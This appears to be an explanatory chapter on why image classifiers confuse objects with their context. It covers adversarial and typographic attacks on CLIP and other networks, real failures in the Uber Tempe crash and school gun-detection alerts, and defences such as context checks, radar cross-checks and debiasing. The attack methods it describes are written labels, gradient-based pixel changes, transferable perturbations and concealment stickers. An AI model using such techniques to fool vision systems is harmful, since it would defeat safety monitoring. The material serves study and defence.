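A handwritten note can mislead CLIP because the model learned to recognize written words. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines individual neurons in CLIP, the units whose outputs serve as features. OpenAI's summary of the work describes one neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$".

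Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could therefore make CLIP label it "piggy bank". The Decoder also describes an apple that was labeled an iPod because it had a note reading "iPod" on it, and a dog that was labeled a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture. OpenAI points out that this attack needs only pen and paper.

The note acts through the context term. When captions repeat the words in a picture, as they might for a shop sign or a book cover, CLIP learns to link visible writing to a class name. A note with the class name on it can then be strong evidence for that class, even if the object is not.

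The same error can happen by accident. If a schooner is moored in front of a building accurately marked "Fireboat Station", the sign gives CLIP a written cue for the wrong name. A tester can check whether the sign contributed to an error by painting over the letters in a copy of the photograph. If this raises the log-odds of "schooner", but painting over an equally large piece of blank wall hardly changes them, the writing contributed to the error.

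OpenAI believed that earlier systems did not have this weakness. An ordinary supervised classifier has no text network, so a word in the picture has no direct link to a class name. The classifier could still learn to associate certain lettering with a class, for example if many fireboats in its training pictures had "FIRE" painted on the hull.

The demonstrations used one of the smaller CLIP models, and the examples alone don't show how often the attack succeeds. They are also a poor guide to how a multimodal language model would respond. Such a model may read the sign and still name the vessel correctly, or it may use the sign as evidence for "fireboat". A tester can check by asking the model about the same photograph with and without the words.

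### Changing the pixels slightly

The last method makes changes that a person may not notice. Elsayed and colleagues reproduce a well-known example in which a small change to a photograph of a panda causes a classifier to label it "gibbon".

Many small changes can add up to a large effect. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them across its full range would change the log-odds by 0.01 (an invented figure). If someone changes every number by 1/255 of its range in random directions, the effects mostly cancel, and the log-odds typically move by about 0.015. If each change is instead chosen to raise the odds of "fireboat", the effects add up to 5.9, which is more than enough to overcome the schooner's lead of 1.1.

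Real networks are not this simple, but the arithmetic explains why a network can classify a picture correctly despite random noise, yet misclassify it after a smaller, carefully chosen change. An attacker can use the network's weights to calculate the directions in which to change the picture. Such changes often work on other networks too, so an attacker without access to the weights can sometimes use a similar network instead.

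A person would describe the vessel and the harbour in the same words before and after the attack. The attack therefore alters the model's estimate of the object and context terms, but not the object or context that people see. Whether this resembles the harbour error depends on what the tiny patterns represent in the network.

Zhao, Dang and Larson (2022), in *The Importance of Image Interpretation*, propose that a picture of a mug should count as adversarial if the classifier labels it "turnip", but not if it labels it "cup". By this standard, changing the label "schooner" to "yawl" is a weaker attack than changing it to "fireboat". The 2022 expert panel similarly treated some benign errors as less serious than others.

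### Attacks that use predictive features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the tiny patterns are real evidence about the class. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label. For two classes, coded as $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $\phi$ is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)] \geq \rho$$

for some $\rho$ above zero, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pictures. The feature is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each picture:

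$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Bigr] \geq \gamma$$

for some $\gamma$ above zero. A feature can be useful without being robust. A faint texture might be more common on fireboats than on schooners and help to tell them apart in ordinary photographs, yet a change too small to see could reverse it. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such a feature, because it improves accuracy on unaltered pictures.

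To test the claim, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels, such as schooners labelled "fireboat". The researchers trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

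The new network learned a good deal about real fireboats from the alterations, which should not have happened if they were only quirks of the first network. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test pictures from CIFAR-10, which are small, and from a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
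| Altered, with a random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a new label set by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. With random labels, the altered pictures may contain a little visible evidence for the new class. The last row is a harder test because every picture of one class gets the same wrong label, so a network that learns to go by the visible objects will misclassify real pictures. To classify them correctly, it has to rely on the tiny patterns instead.

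This account also explains why an attack made for one network often fools another, since both have learned similar patterns from similar pictures. Ilyas and colleagues found that network designs that learned more from the altered pictures were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

Elsayed and colleagues found further evidence by testing people. They made changes to pictures that fooled several networks at once, then showed the pictures for about 63 milliseconds each to 38 people, who chose between two names, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes influenced their choices. To check that the changes did more than make pictures harder to see, the researchers also tested pictures that showed neither named object and upside-down versions of the same changes. But the changes were large enough to notice on the screen, so the result may not hold for invisible ones.

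The training objective links these attacks to the harbour error. A network uses spray because spray predicts "fireboat", and on this account it uses invisible patterns for the same reason. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates invisible patterns that are tied to meaningful ones from those that are artefacts of the image collection. The fine texture of ropes could be of the first kind, since it occurs with masts and rigging. A noise pattern from the camera that took most of the fireboat pictures would be of the second kind, and its link to the label would be an ordinary spurious correlation.

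*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the invisible patterns are. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose features from them alone, not just succeed at one classification task.

### Attacks that use the quirks of one network

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some attacks may have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many attacks do in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. For each attacked network, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights. If an altered picture also changes the answers of these four, it probably contains a pattern that all of them learned from the data. If their answers hardly change, the attack exploits a weakness specific to one network, which Crawford and colleagues call a bug.

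The measure is 0 when the four networks respond to the altered picture as they did to the original, and 1 when their responses to the two pictures differ as much as their responses to ordinary pictures from the two classes. In the table, successful attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 are classed as bugs if their value is below 0.05.

| Largest change per pixel value | Correct answers under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
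|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

About half of the successful attacks were bugs when the changes were smallest, but nearly all used shared features when the changes were larger. The cut-off of 0.05 is a choice, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of attack lie on a continuous scale.

They also repeated the relabelling experiment with pictures made to contain as few shared features as possible. The new networks got 11.3% and 7.8% of the ordinary test pictures right, which is close to chance, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% when the experiment used ordinary attacks. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original label for about 86% of the pictures with few shared features, while ordinary attacks kept their wrong label about 95% of the time.

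A bug has little in common with the harbour error because it usually affects only one of five networks trained on the same pictures, whereas all five would probably learn to associate spray with fireboats. The experiments used small pictures and two older network designs, so the proportions could differ in a large current model.

### Attacks as the nearest errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect attacks with accidental errors in another way. They start from a picture that the network labels correctly and add random noise to every pixel value. The strength of the noise is its standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\mu$ is the share of noisy copies that the network mislabels. If a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

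$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $\mu$. If noise of strength 0.1 causes errors in 1% of the copies, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so the same noise moves a typical copy much further, by $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. The nearest error is then more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

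If even 1% of noisy copies of an image are misclassified, we should expect a much smaller deliberate change to cause an error. As in the pixel arithmetic, random noise spreads over thousands of directions, so only a small part of it points towards the boundary, while an attacker can make the whole change in that direction.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and they searched for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. On this view, an attack finds the closest member of a set of errors that random noise also sometimes reaches.

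The formula is less exact for a single picture. The model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", and the formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246. A search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

A theorem shows that, for a boundary of any shape, if a network mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, and $\mu$ is less than half, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A training method can therefore keep most noisy pictures far from every error only if it also makes errors in noise very rare.

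This is good evidence that small deliberate changes and random noise expose the same errors. It applies to a grainy photograph of a schooner at night, which a model can misclassify without an attacker, but much less to the harbour photograph, which is sharp and clear. Going from grey water to a fountain changes the picture in a structured way, and the network's error rate under random speckle does not show how it will respond to water jets.

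### Why protection against one rarely helps with the other

If attacks and natural errors had exactly the same cause, a network that resisted one should also resist the other. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Some conditions used artificial changes, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and attacks on the pixels. Others used unaltered pictures from new sources, including ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and video frames.

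A more accurate model usually does better on new pictures as well, so Taori and colleagues adjusted for this. They fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it exceeds that prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary pictures and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new ones. Suppose standard models with 80% accuracy on ImageNet usually get 68% on photographs from a new harbour (invented numbers). A model that gets 80% on ImageNet and 72% on the harbour photographs has an effective robustness of 4 percentage points. If it gets only 68% on the harbour photographs, its effective robustness is zero, even if it is highly accurate on images with artificial noise.

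A model's resistance to artificial changes predicted its resistance to natural ones only weakly, at best. Most methods for resisting artificial changes gave no effective robustness on the unaltered pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues had likewise found that training a network against pixel attacks hardly improved its accuracy on ImageNet-A.

The video frames were an exception. Taori and colleagues scored each model by its worst result among several neighbouring frames that looked alike to people. Models trained against pixel attacks exceeded the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense if the differences between such frames resemble small pixel changes. But the training also lowered the models' general accuracy, so they gained little in practice. By the same measure, the ResNet-50 versions scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower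 on the two collections than the same network without this training.

These results are strong evidence that pixel attacks cannot replace tests on natural pictures, but weaker evidence that the errors have separate causes. A repair can remove one bad cue and leave another, even if the network learned both in the same way. For example, painting out the fountain does not help a model that mislabels schooners because they were rare in training.

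Ilyas and colleagues' definitions suggest why the protection rarely carries over. A jet of water is a robust feature, because no tiny change to the pixels can remove it. Training against tiny changes therefore doesn't penalize the network for using spray, and might make it rely on spray more. The theory that attacks use predictive features is compatible with Taori and colleagues' results, as long as attacks and accidental errors can depend on different features.

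How closely an attack resembles the harbour error depends on the method. A chosen background or a sign on a wall can mislead a model through the same visible cues that cause accidental errors. A pixel attack usually exploits other patterns, which the network learned because they also helped to predict the label, and a bug may not involve a learned pattern at all. A model's resistance to pixel attacks is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will recognise a schooner beside a fountain.

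## Judging whether a failure in use was an accident or an attack

If a port opens a channel only to fireboats, a schooner's skipper has a reason to want the port's camera to label the schooner "fireboat". When the camera does so, the label doesn't show whether the skipper intended it, because anchoring in front of the fountain produces the same picture whether it was deliberate or not. The confidence score doesn't show this either, because the unaltered candle and the toaster sticker described earlier both produced wrong labels at 99% confidence or more.

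How common attacks are in a given setting matters as much as any test. Write $A$ for an attack, $N$ for an accident and $e$ for the result of a test. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid e)}{P(N\mid e)} = \frac{P(e\mid A)}{P(e\mid N)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(N)}$$

In an invented example, a camera mislabels 500 vessels a year by accident and one because of an attack. The odds that a given error is an attack are then 1 to 500. A test result that is 20 times as likely after an attack as after an accident raises the odds to 1 to 25, which is still a probability of only about 4%.

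In real systems too, false alarms can far outnumber real threats. At 27 high schools in Baltimore, door scanners process 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Nearly all of these alerts, about 4,200 a morning, are for things like laptops and drink containers. The schools reported no weapons for the previous school year and one BB gun for the current one. These scanners are not image models, but the same arithmetic applies to a camera that watches a crowd.

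### Five checks

The tester should begin with images that nobody has had a chance to edit, such as the camera's original file, the frames just before and after it, and a new photograph of the same scene. If the model labels the schooner "fireboat" in all of them, an edit to one file can't explain the error, and the cause lies in the scene. It could still be deliberate, since a sticker on the hull would appear in every frame. If only the submitted copy gets the wrong label, someone may have altered its pixels. But resizing and compression also change pixels, and even neighbouring video frames can get different labels. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of the submitted copy with the original is therefore better evidence than the change of label.

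The next step is to try a new angle or crop. If the error disappears when the camera moves a few metres along the quay, the cause could be a chance alignment of masts and spray, or a pixel attack of the kind that small crops and rotations undo. Other pixel attacks and printed patches can survive such changes, so an error that persists doesn't rule out an attack. Following the vessel is more informative. If the label is still "fireboat" after the schooner has sailed away from the fountain, the cause is the schooner itself or something attached to it, and someone should inspect the hull.

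The third check is to cover one region at a time with a plain square and record the log-odds of "schooner" against "fireboat". If covering a small area restores the right label, the content of that area matters more than its size. Spray and signs on fireboat stations are naturally associated with fireboats, so either could cause the error by accident. A printed pattern that serves no purpose on a hull is much harder to explain as an accident. If no single square makes a difference, the cause may be a deliberate change spread over the whole picture, but haze or a rare view would give the same result.

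This check can also miss a cue that appears twice. Suppose the fountain has two jets and each lowers the log-odds by 3.0 (another invented figure). The vessel contributes 1.1, so the total is −4.9. Covering one jet raises the total to −1.9, but the label stays "fireboat". A tester who looks only at labels would wrongly conclude that neither jet matters. As with the painted-out sign, the tester should also cover equally large areas that ought not to affect the result.

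Running other models on the same picture shows how widely they share the error. If only one model gives the wrong label, the cause may be an attack built for that model or too few schooners in its training data. If several do, the cause may be a common association, such as spray with fireboats, or an attack that transfers between models. The second model should have a different design from the first. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) tested computer-generated stickers meant to hide a vessel from a camera system. The stickers succeeded in 18–29% of attempts against models related to the one used to design them, but in only 5–8% against a model of another design. Each rate comes from fewer than 40 pictures, so the figures are uncertain.

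The last check compares the model's classification with a second source, such as radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) or a person on the quay. A conflict is good evidence that the classification is wrong, but it does not show why. Agreement can also mislead, because radar may confirm that a vessel is there without measuring anything that distinguishes a schooner from a fireboat, or the tester may match the camera image to another boat's radar track.

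These results are not independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence. An error caused by the fountain will probably recur in new photographs and in other models for the same reason. Evidence from outside the model is often stronger, such as an edited file, a removable sticker, or a record of many near-identical uploads from one account. If an attacker submits an unaltered photograph that the model already misclassifies, the image will contain no evidence of the attack.

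### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, the driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the impact but did not correctly predict her path or slow the car in response to her.

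The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet from that spot. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the investigators: "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

In the log-odds formula, such a rule acts like a context term of minus infinity, so no evidence from the object can outweigh it, however clearly the sensors show a person. The failure would therefore recur for any pedestrian far enough from a crosswalk, without anyone trying to cause it. This is much better evidence of an accident than the labels, which kept changing as the car approached. An investigator could easily mistake those changes for a sign that someone had interfered with the images.

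The wrong labels also affected the system's predictions of her movement. IEEE Spectrum reports that the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel in the next lane in the same direction as the car, and that an unknown object would stay still. Each time the label changed, the system treated her as a new object and lost the history of her movement.

The car's lidar, radar and cameras detected an object, but the car still failed to identify it correctly and predict its path. Volvo had fitted the car with its own system for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, which might have helped, but that system was designed to switch off while Uber's was being tested.

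The sequence of labels and the missing provision for jaywalkers are documented, but it is only an inference that the bicycle the pedestrian was pushing led to the label "bicyclist", or that the dark contributed to "vehicle". Her death also had other causes. The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to leave the response to the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its safety culture.

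### A bag of crisps, a clarinet and an unseen gun

On 20 October 2025, software that searches security-camera footage for guns sent an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' timeline (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

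The principal had not noticed the cancellation. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, quotes a report by the state's inspector general for education, which found that zooming in on the image on a phone could make a user miss the message. Allen and three friends are now suing the school system, the police and Omnilert, the company behind the software. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their account, in which eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran at the boys, then handcuffed and searched them. People caught the image error after two minutes, but the police still responded because the correction was not passed on.

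The cause of the alert is less certain. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's moving hand, and said the system had not detected the bag alone as a threat. Allen said in an interview quoted by ABC 17 News that he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out".

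In all of these accounts, his hands mattered, but the accounts differ on how much the bag mattered. Each explains a single image after the event. To separate the causes, someone could run the software on new footage from the same camera at the same time of evening, showing Allen's pose without a bag, the bag lying on the bench, and the pose with a dull paper bag. If the pose alone sets off the alert, the bag wasn't needed to trigger it. If the alert requires both the pose and the shiny bag, the company's account is closer to the truth.

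Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone staged the scene. Allen was waiting for a lift home after football practice and had nothing to gain from an alert. The picture alone could not have supplied this evidence about the situation.

The inspector general also found no bias in the alert, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects, not race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that racial bias contributed. Leaving race out of a system's inputs does not guarantee equal error rates, because lighting, contrast and the training images can affect groups differently. Comparing false alerts across groups would provide better evidence than describing the inputs.

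The lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, and that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the 99% figure goes beyond what the inspector general found. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts it passed on to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both rates apply to the same stream of alerts, then of every 10,000 objects flagged, 400 reached the schools and fewer than 4 required a call.

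Some of the other alerts were for replica weapons or objects worth a closer look, so not all of them were errors. Still, a 90% score means little without a record of how often earlier alerts with that score were for real guns.

A clarinet set off a similar alert at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, which uses software from another company, ZeroEyes. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company's human analysts are supposed to confirm each alert before it goes to the school, yet the school still went into lockdown. The principal then asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of "pretending to have a weapon", but it is unclear from the message whether the student was pretending. If the student held the clarinet like a rifle as a joke, they were probably not trying to fool the software, so the alert would still be an accident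 rather than an attack.

Investigators can also mistake an object the cameras never captured for one that was successfully disguised. In January 2025 a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, and Omnilert's gun detection system was running but raised no alert for his pistol. *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (Undark, 2026) reports that, according to the company, he had not brandished it in view of any camera running gun detection. On that account, the failure was neither a misclassification nor an attack on the model, because the model never received an image of the gun.

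### Objects that do not fit the scene

Some defences use the rest of the picture to try to detect an attack. Route Fifty's *What's wrong with this picture?* describes a project at the University of California, Riverside, that trains a system on which objects usually appear together. The system then checks whether each named object in a new scene fits the setting and the other objects. A boat in the clouds or a horse in a hospital would fail this check. A "speed limit" label on a stop sign might also fail, because crosswalk lines and street-name signs usually surround a stop sign at a junction.

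This context-consistency check works when an attack changes the name of one object and leaves its surroundings intact. It is much less useful when the surroundings support the wrong name. In the invented counts used earlier, spray appears with fireboats at 40 times the chance level and with schooners at only twice the chance level. With a threshold of five times the chance level, the check would flag the correct answer for the harbour photograph, "schooner", and accept the wrong one, "fireboat".

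Genuine scenes can also be unusual. A schooner on a lorry, on its way to a repair yard, fits its surroundings as badly as a boat in the clouds. The check measures how unusual a combination is, but neither the training images nor the new picture shows why the combination occurred. Making the check less strict lets through more genuine scenes, but also more attacks.

Suppose a port collects 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show honest but unusual scenes and 10 contain an attack (all numbers are invented). A check that flags 9 of the attacks, 80 of the unusual scenes and no ordinary pictures would look excellent in a test containing only attacks and ordinary pictures. But in the port's collection, only 9 of its 89 flags, or about 10%, would point to an attack. Route Fifty gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the Riverside method, so it could perform better or worse than this.

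Uber's crosswalk rule was a crude assumption about which objects belong where, and it excluded the right answer because the scene was unusual. If a system instead flags an unusual scene for a person to review, or slows the car down, it does far less harm when the scene turns out to be genuine.

### Comparing a vessel's class with its motion

Context and appearance both come from the picture, so someone who controls what the camera sees may be able to control both. Reifschneider's November 2026 study is about shore cameras that protect a port from uncrewed attack boats, some of which have been disguised as fishing boats. Stickers tested in the study sometimes hid a boat from the camera but never gave it a harmless label in 420 attempts. A hidden boat still leaves a radar track, so a simple comparison of the two sensors can flag the missing camera detection. That comparison would not flag a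 boat that looks like ordinary traffic, because both sensors detect it.

Reifschneider therefore compares the class that the camera assigns with motion that another sensor measures independently.

1. The camera gives the vessel a class, such as sailing, fishing or recreational (a motor pleasure craft).
2. Radar measures its speed and its closing rate, which is how quickly it approaches the protected site.
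3. The program compares these measurements with limits set from the recorded movements of harmless traffic, using separate limits for a class where there are enough records.
4. If the vessel exceeds a limit, the program flags it for attention.

No public recordings of real attacks exist to test these checks on, so Reifschneider took real tracks of harmless vessels and replaced the last part of each with a simulated run at the site. The closing-rate check flagged 94–95% of direct approaches at 15–20 knots by craft labelled recreational. A check on speed alone flagged about 12%, because harmless pleasure craft often pass by at that speed. Flagging vessels that failed either check caught about as many as the closing-rate check alone.

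Together, the checks raised false alarms on 4.9% of all harmless encounters and 12.3% of those with recreational craft. At that rate, a port with 1,000 harmless encounters with recreational craft would get about 123 false alarms. If, for illustration, one disguised boat also came in, it would account for at most 1 of about 124 alarms. Reifschneider therefore recommends using the checks to decide which vessels to look at first, not as proof that a vessel is hostile.

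The check compares the camera's label with the object's motion, but its ability to flag approaches came mostly from measuring motion towards the site. With one closing-rate limit for every class, it still flagged 90–91% of the same approaches. The label might matter more for slower classes such as sailing boats, but the study had too few examples to establish this.

The study's conditions were also simpler than those of a field test. In place of radar data, it uses one week of position reports broadcast by vessels in US waters. These reports leave out small craft that do not broadcast, and they lack the noise and gaps of real radar data. The simulated boats change speed instantly and then hold it, and the study assumes that the program always matches the camera image to the right track.

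The harmless tracks use the type that each vessel reported rather than a label from a camera, so the false-alarm rates leave out the effect of ordinary image errors. If a camera accidentally labeled a fast ferry "sailing", the ferry would exceed the limits for that class and raise the same flag as a disguised boat.

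## Reducing these errors

The harbour picture has log-odds of −1.9 for "schooner" against "fireboat", so adding 2.0 to the "schooner" logit for every image would correct its label, but it would also mislabel some fireboats as schooners. A useful repair acts on the cause of the error. Testing the repair requires photographs that nobody used to choose it, in this case schooners and fireboats, each with and without spray. The repair has worked if accuracy rises for schooners in spray and does not fall for the other three groups.

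### Pasting objects beside unlikely neighbours

If the training pictures link spray to fireboats, engineers can change the pictures. Gairola and colleagues do this with Anchor-Atypicality Sampling, which pastes extra objects into training pictures, favouring unlikely combinations.

1. The program takes the largest labelled object in a picture as the anchor.
2. It picks a random number of objects to paste, usually up to 19.
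3. For each one it draws a class, giving more weight to classes that seldom appear with the anchor.
4. It pastes a cut-out of that class at a random position and adds the object to the picture's labels.

The probability of drawing class $j$ for anchor $a$ is

$$P(j\mid a) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\frac{1-\mathrm{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the program prefers unlikely partners. At $\beta=0$ every class is equally likely, and Gairola and colleagues use 3.5. The invented NPMI values from earlier were 0.76 for fireboat and spray and 0.09 for schooner and spray. With those values, a picture dominated by spray would receive a schooner about 3.2 times as often as a fireboat.

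Gairola and colleagues apply the rule to a model already trained with ordinary pasting. They also add a few generated scenes with unlikely combinations, then average the new weights with the old ones. The table shows the gap between a model's scores on typical and atypical pictures, for natural photographs from COCO and synthetic scenes from STRANGE-Bench.

| Model | Training | Natural gap | Synthetic gap |
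|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 classifier | Standard | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| DINOv3 classifier | Ordinary pasting | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| DINOv3 classifier | Anchor-Atypicality Sampling | 3.9 | −0.8 |
| Co-DINO detector | Standard | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Co-DINO detector | Ordinary pasting | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Co-DINO detector | Anchor-Atypicality Sampling | 8.5 | 2.1 |

The largest reductions, both for DINOv3, are 1.6 points on natural photographs and 23.0 on synthetic scenes. Ordinary pasting accounts for 1.4 and 22.9 of those points. Over four training runs with each method, the gap on natural photographs averaged 4.2 points with ordinary pasting and 4.1 with the new rule, which prefers unlikely partners. That difference is well within the variation between runs. The new rule helped the detector more, and the detector's overall score on COCO also rose from 52.1 to 52.9.

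The synthetic gap was initially four times as large, so it had more room to shrink, but it also shrank more in proportion. Pasting removed all of it and less than a third of the natural gap. This may be because pictures with pasted objects look more like synthetic scenes than photographs. Atypical photographs may also be harder to classify for reasons other than the neighbours.

Gairola and colleagues tested the first explanation. The gains persisted on classes absent from the generated training scenes and, for two detectors, on scenes produced by a smaller version of the image generator. The model had therefore learned more than the look of particular scenes. But on photographs from another collection, Objects365, DINOv3's gap fell only from 7.9 to 7.7. A port that retrains its model this way will probably see a reduction closer to this small one than to the large one.

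Varying the surrounding objects works better than removing them. When Gairola and colleagues erased one of the two kinds of object in a picture and trained on the remaining one, the synthetic gap fell only from 20.0 to 18.2, and the natural gap grew from 4.8 to 5.2. They suggest that this training shows the model the object alone more often, which does not prepare it to recognise the object among unfamiliar ones. In the case of schooners and harbours, this favours training on schooners in many settings over schooners cut out on a blank background.

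The method requires labelled objects, a stock of cut-outs and access to the model's training. Retraining only the last layer of DINOv3 takes less compute and reduced the synthetic gap from 23.9 to 6.0, but it also lowered the model's score on ordinary COCO pictures from 74.6 to 73.0. Gairola and colleagues did not try the method on CLIP or on multimodal language models, which learn their associations from web data.

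### Generating the missing photographs

A pasted schooner has the wrong light and no reflection in the water. An image generator can draw a more natural scene, but the scene may look nothing like the port's own photographs. *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (Liang, Tureci and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adapting the generator to each training picture.

If a picture shows a person on skis, the program fine-tunes the generator until new words stand for the skis, the person and the rest of the scene. It then has the generator produce the same scene with skis but no person, or with something else in the person's place. For pictures with several objects, a segmentation model checks the results, and the program discards any that still contain the person. For a picture of a schooner in a port, the generator would keep the schooner and change the setting to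 a fountain.

Liang and colleagues tested this on NICO, a collection of pictures covering 60 object classes in 6 kinds of setting. Adding 229,000 generated pictures to the training set raised accuracy on the worst combination of object and setting from 35.0% to 49.2%, and overall accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. Pictures generated from only the names of the object and setting did not improve accuracy on the worst combination (33.5%). A competing method, which steers the generator with feedback from the classifier, also reached 49.2%, so this result did not require adapting the generator to every picture.

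It helped more on COCO, where pictures contain several objects. Liang and colleagues looked at 20 classes that usually appear with one particular other object. The first row below shows standard training, the second a training penalty that gives more weight to the rare pictures, and the third the generated pictures. Scores are mean average precision.

| Training | Without the companion | With the companion |
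|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.1 | 64.8 |
| Reweighted penalty | 28.2 | 59.9 |
| 96,000 generated pictures added | 29.5 | 66.4 |

Reweighting improved results on the rare pictures but worsened them on the common ones, while generated pictures improved results on both. The two columns still differ by almost 37 points. A separate measure compares how strongly a model predicts an object with and without its companion, and it improved for only 3 of 14 classes. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from recognising the objects better everywhere, and less from depending less on companions.

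Fine-tuning a generator on every picture takes a lot of computing time. The generated pictures also introduced new associations, such as wine glasses with dining tables. A generator prompted for schooners in front of fountains might draw a stone quay in every picture, which could make the quay a cue for "schooner". The final test should therefore use real photographs, including some that show other vessels at stone quays.

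### Correcting the scores of a finished model

Many users cannot retrain their model. Peng and colleagues correct CLIP's scores while it classifies a picture. Their program estimates how much each patch of the image belongs to the background: the less a patch resembles any of the listed classes, the more it counts. It combines the patches into a background embedding $C(z)$ and subtracts part of the background's score from that of the whole picture:

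$$S'_c = S_c(\text{picture}) - \hat\lambda\, S_c(C(z))$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP gives the harbour photograph scaled scores of 28.0 for "schooner" and 29.9 for "fireboat", and gives the background alone 22.0 and 25.0. Subtracting the full background scores leaves 6.0 and 4.9, so the label changes to "schooner". If $\hat\lambda$ is 0.5, only half of each background score is subtracted, which leaves 17.0 and 17.4, and the label is still "fireboat".

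The program also combines the object's embedding with the embeddings of other scenes and averages the corrected scores. This estimates which name would score highest if the schooner were somewhere else, without generating a picture. The scenes can come from a photograph collection, other pictures in the same batch, or written descriptions.

The main test was Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land and water backgrounds. Peng and colleagues report that accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose by an average of 32.3 points across four CLIP models. For one model, it rose from 50.9% to 82.7% when the scenes came from the same batch, but only to 67.1% when they came from written descriptions. The improvement was smaller on UrbanCars, which places cars in unusual settings. Accuracy on shifted backgrounds there rose from 37.2% to at most 48.0%.

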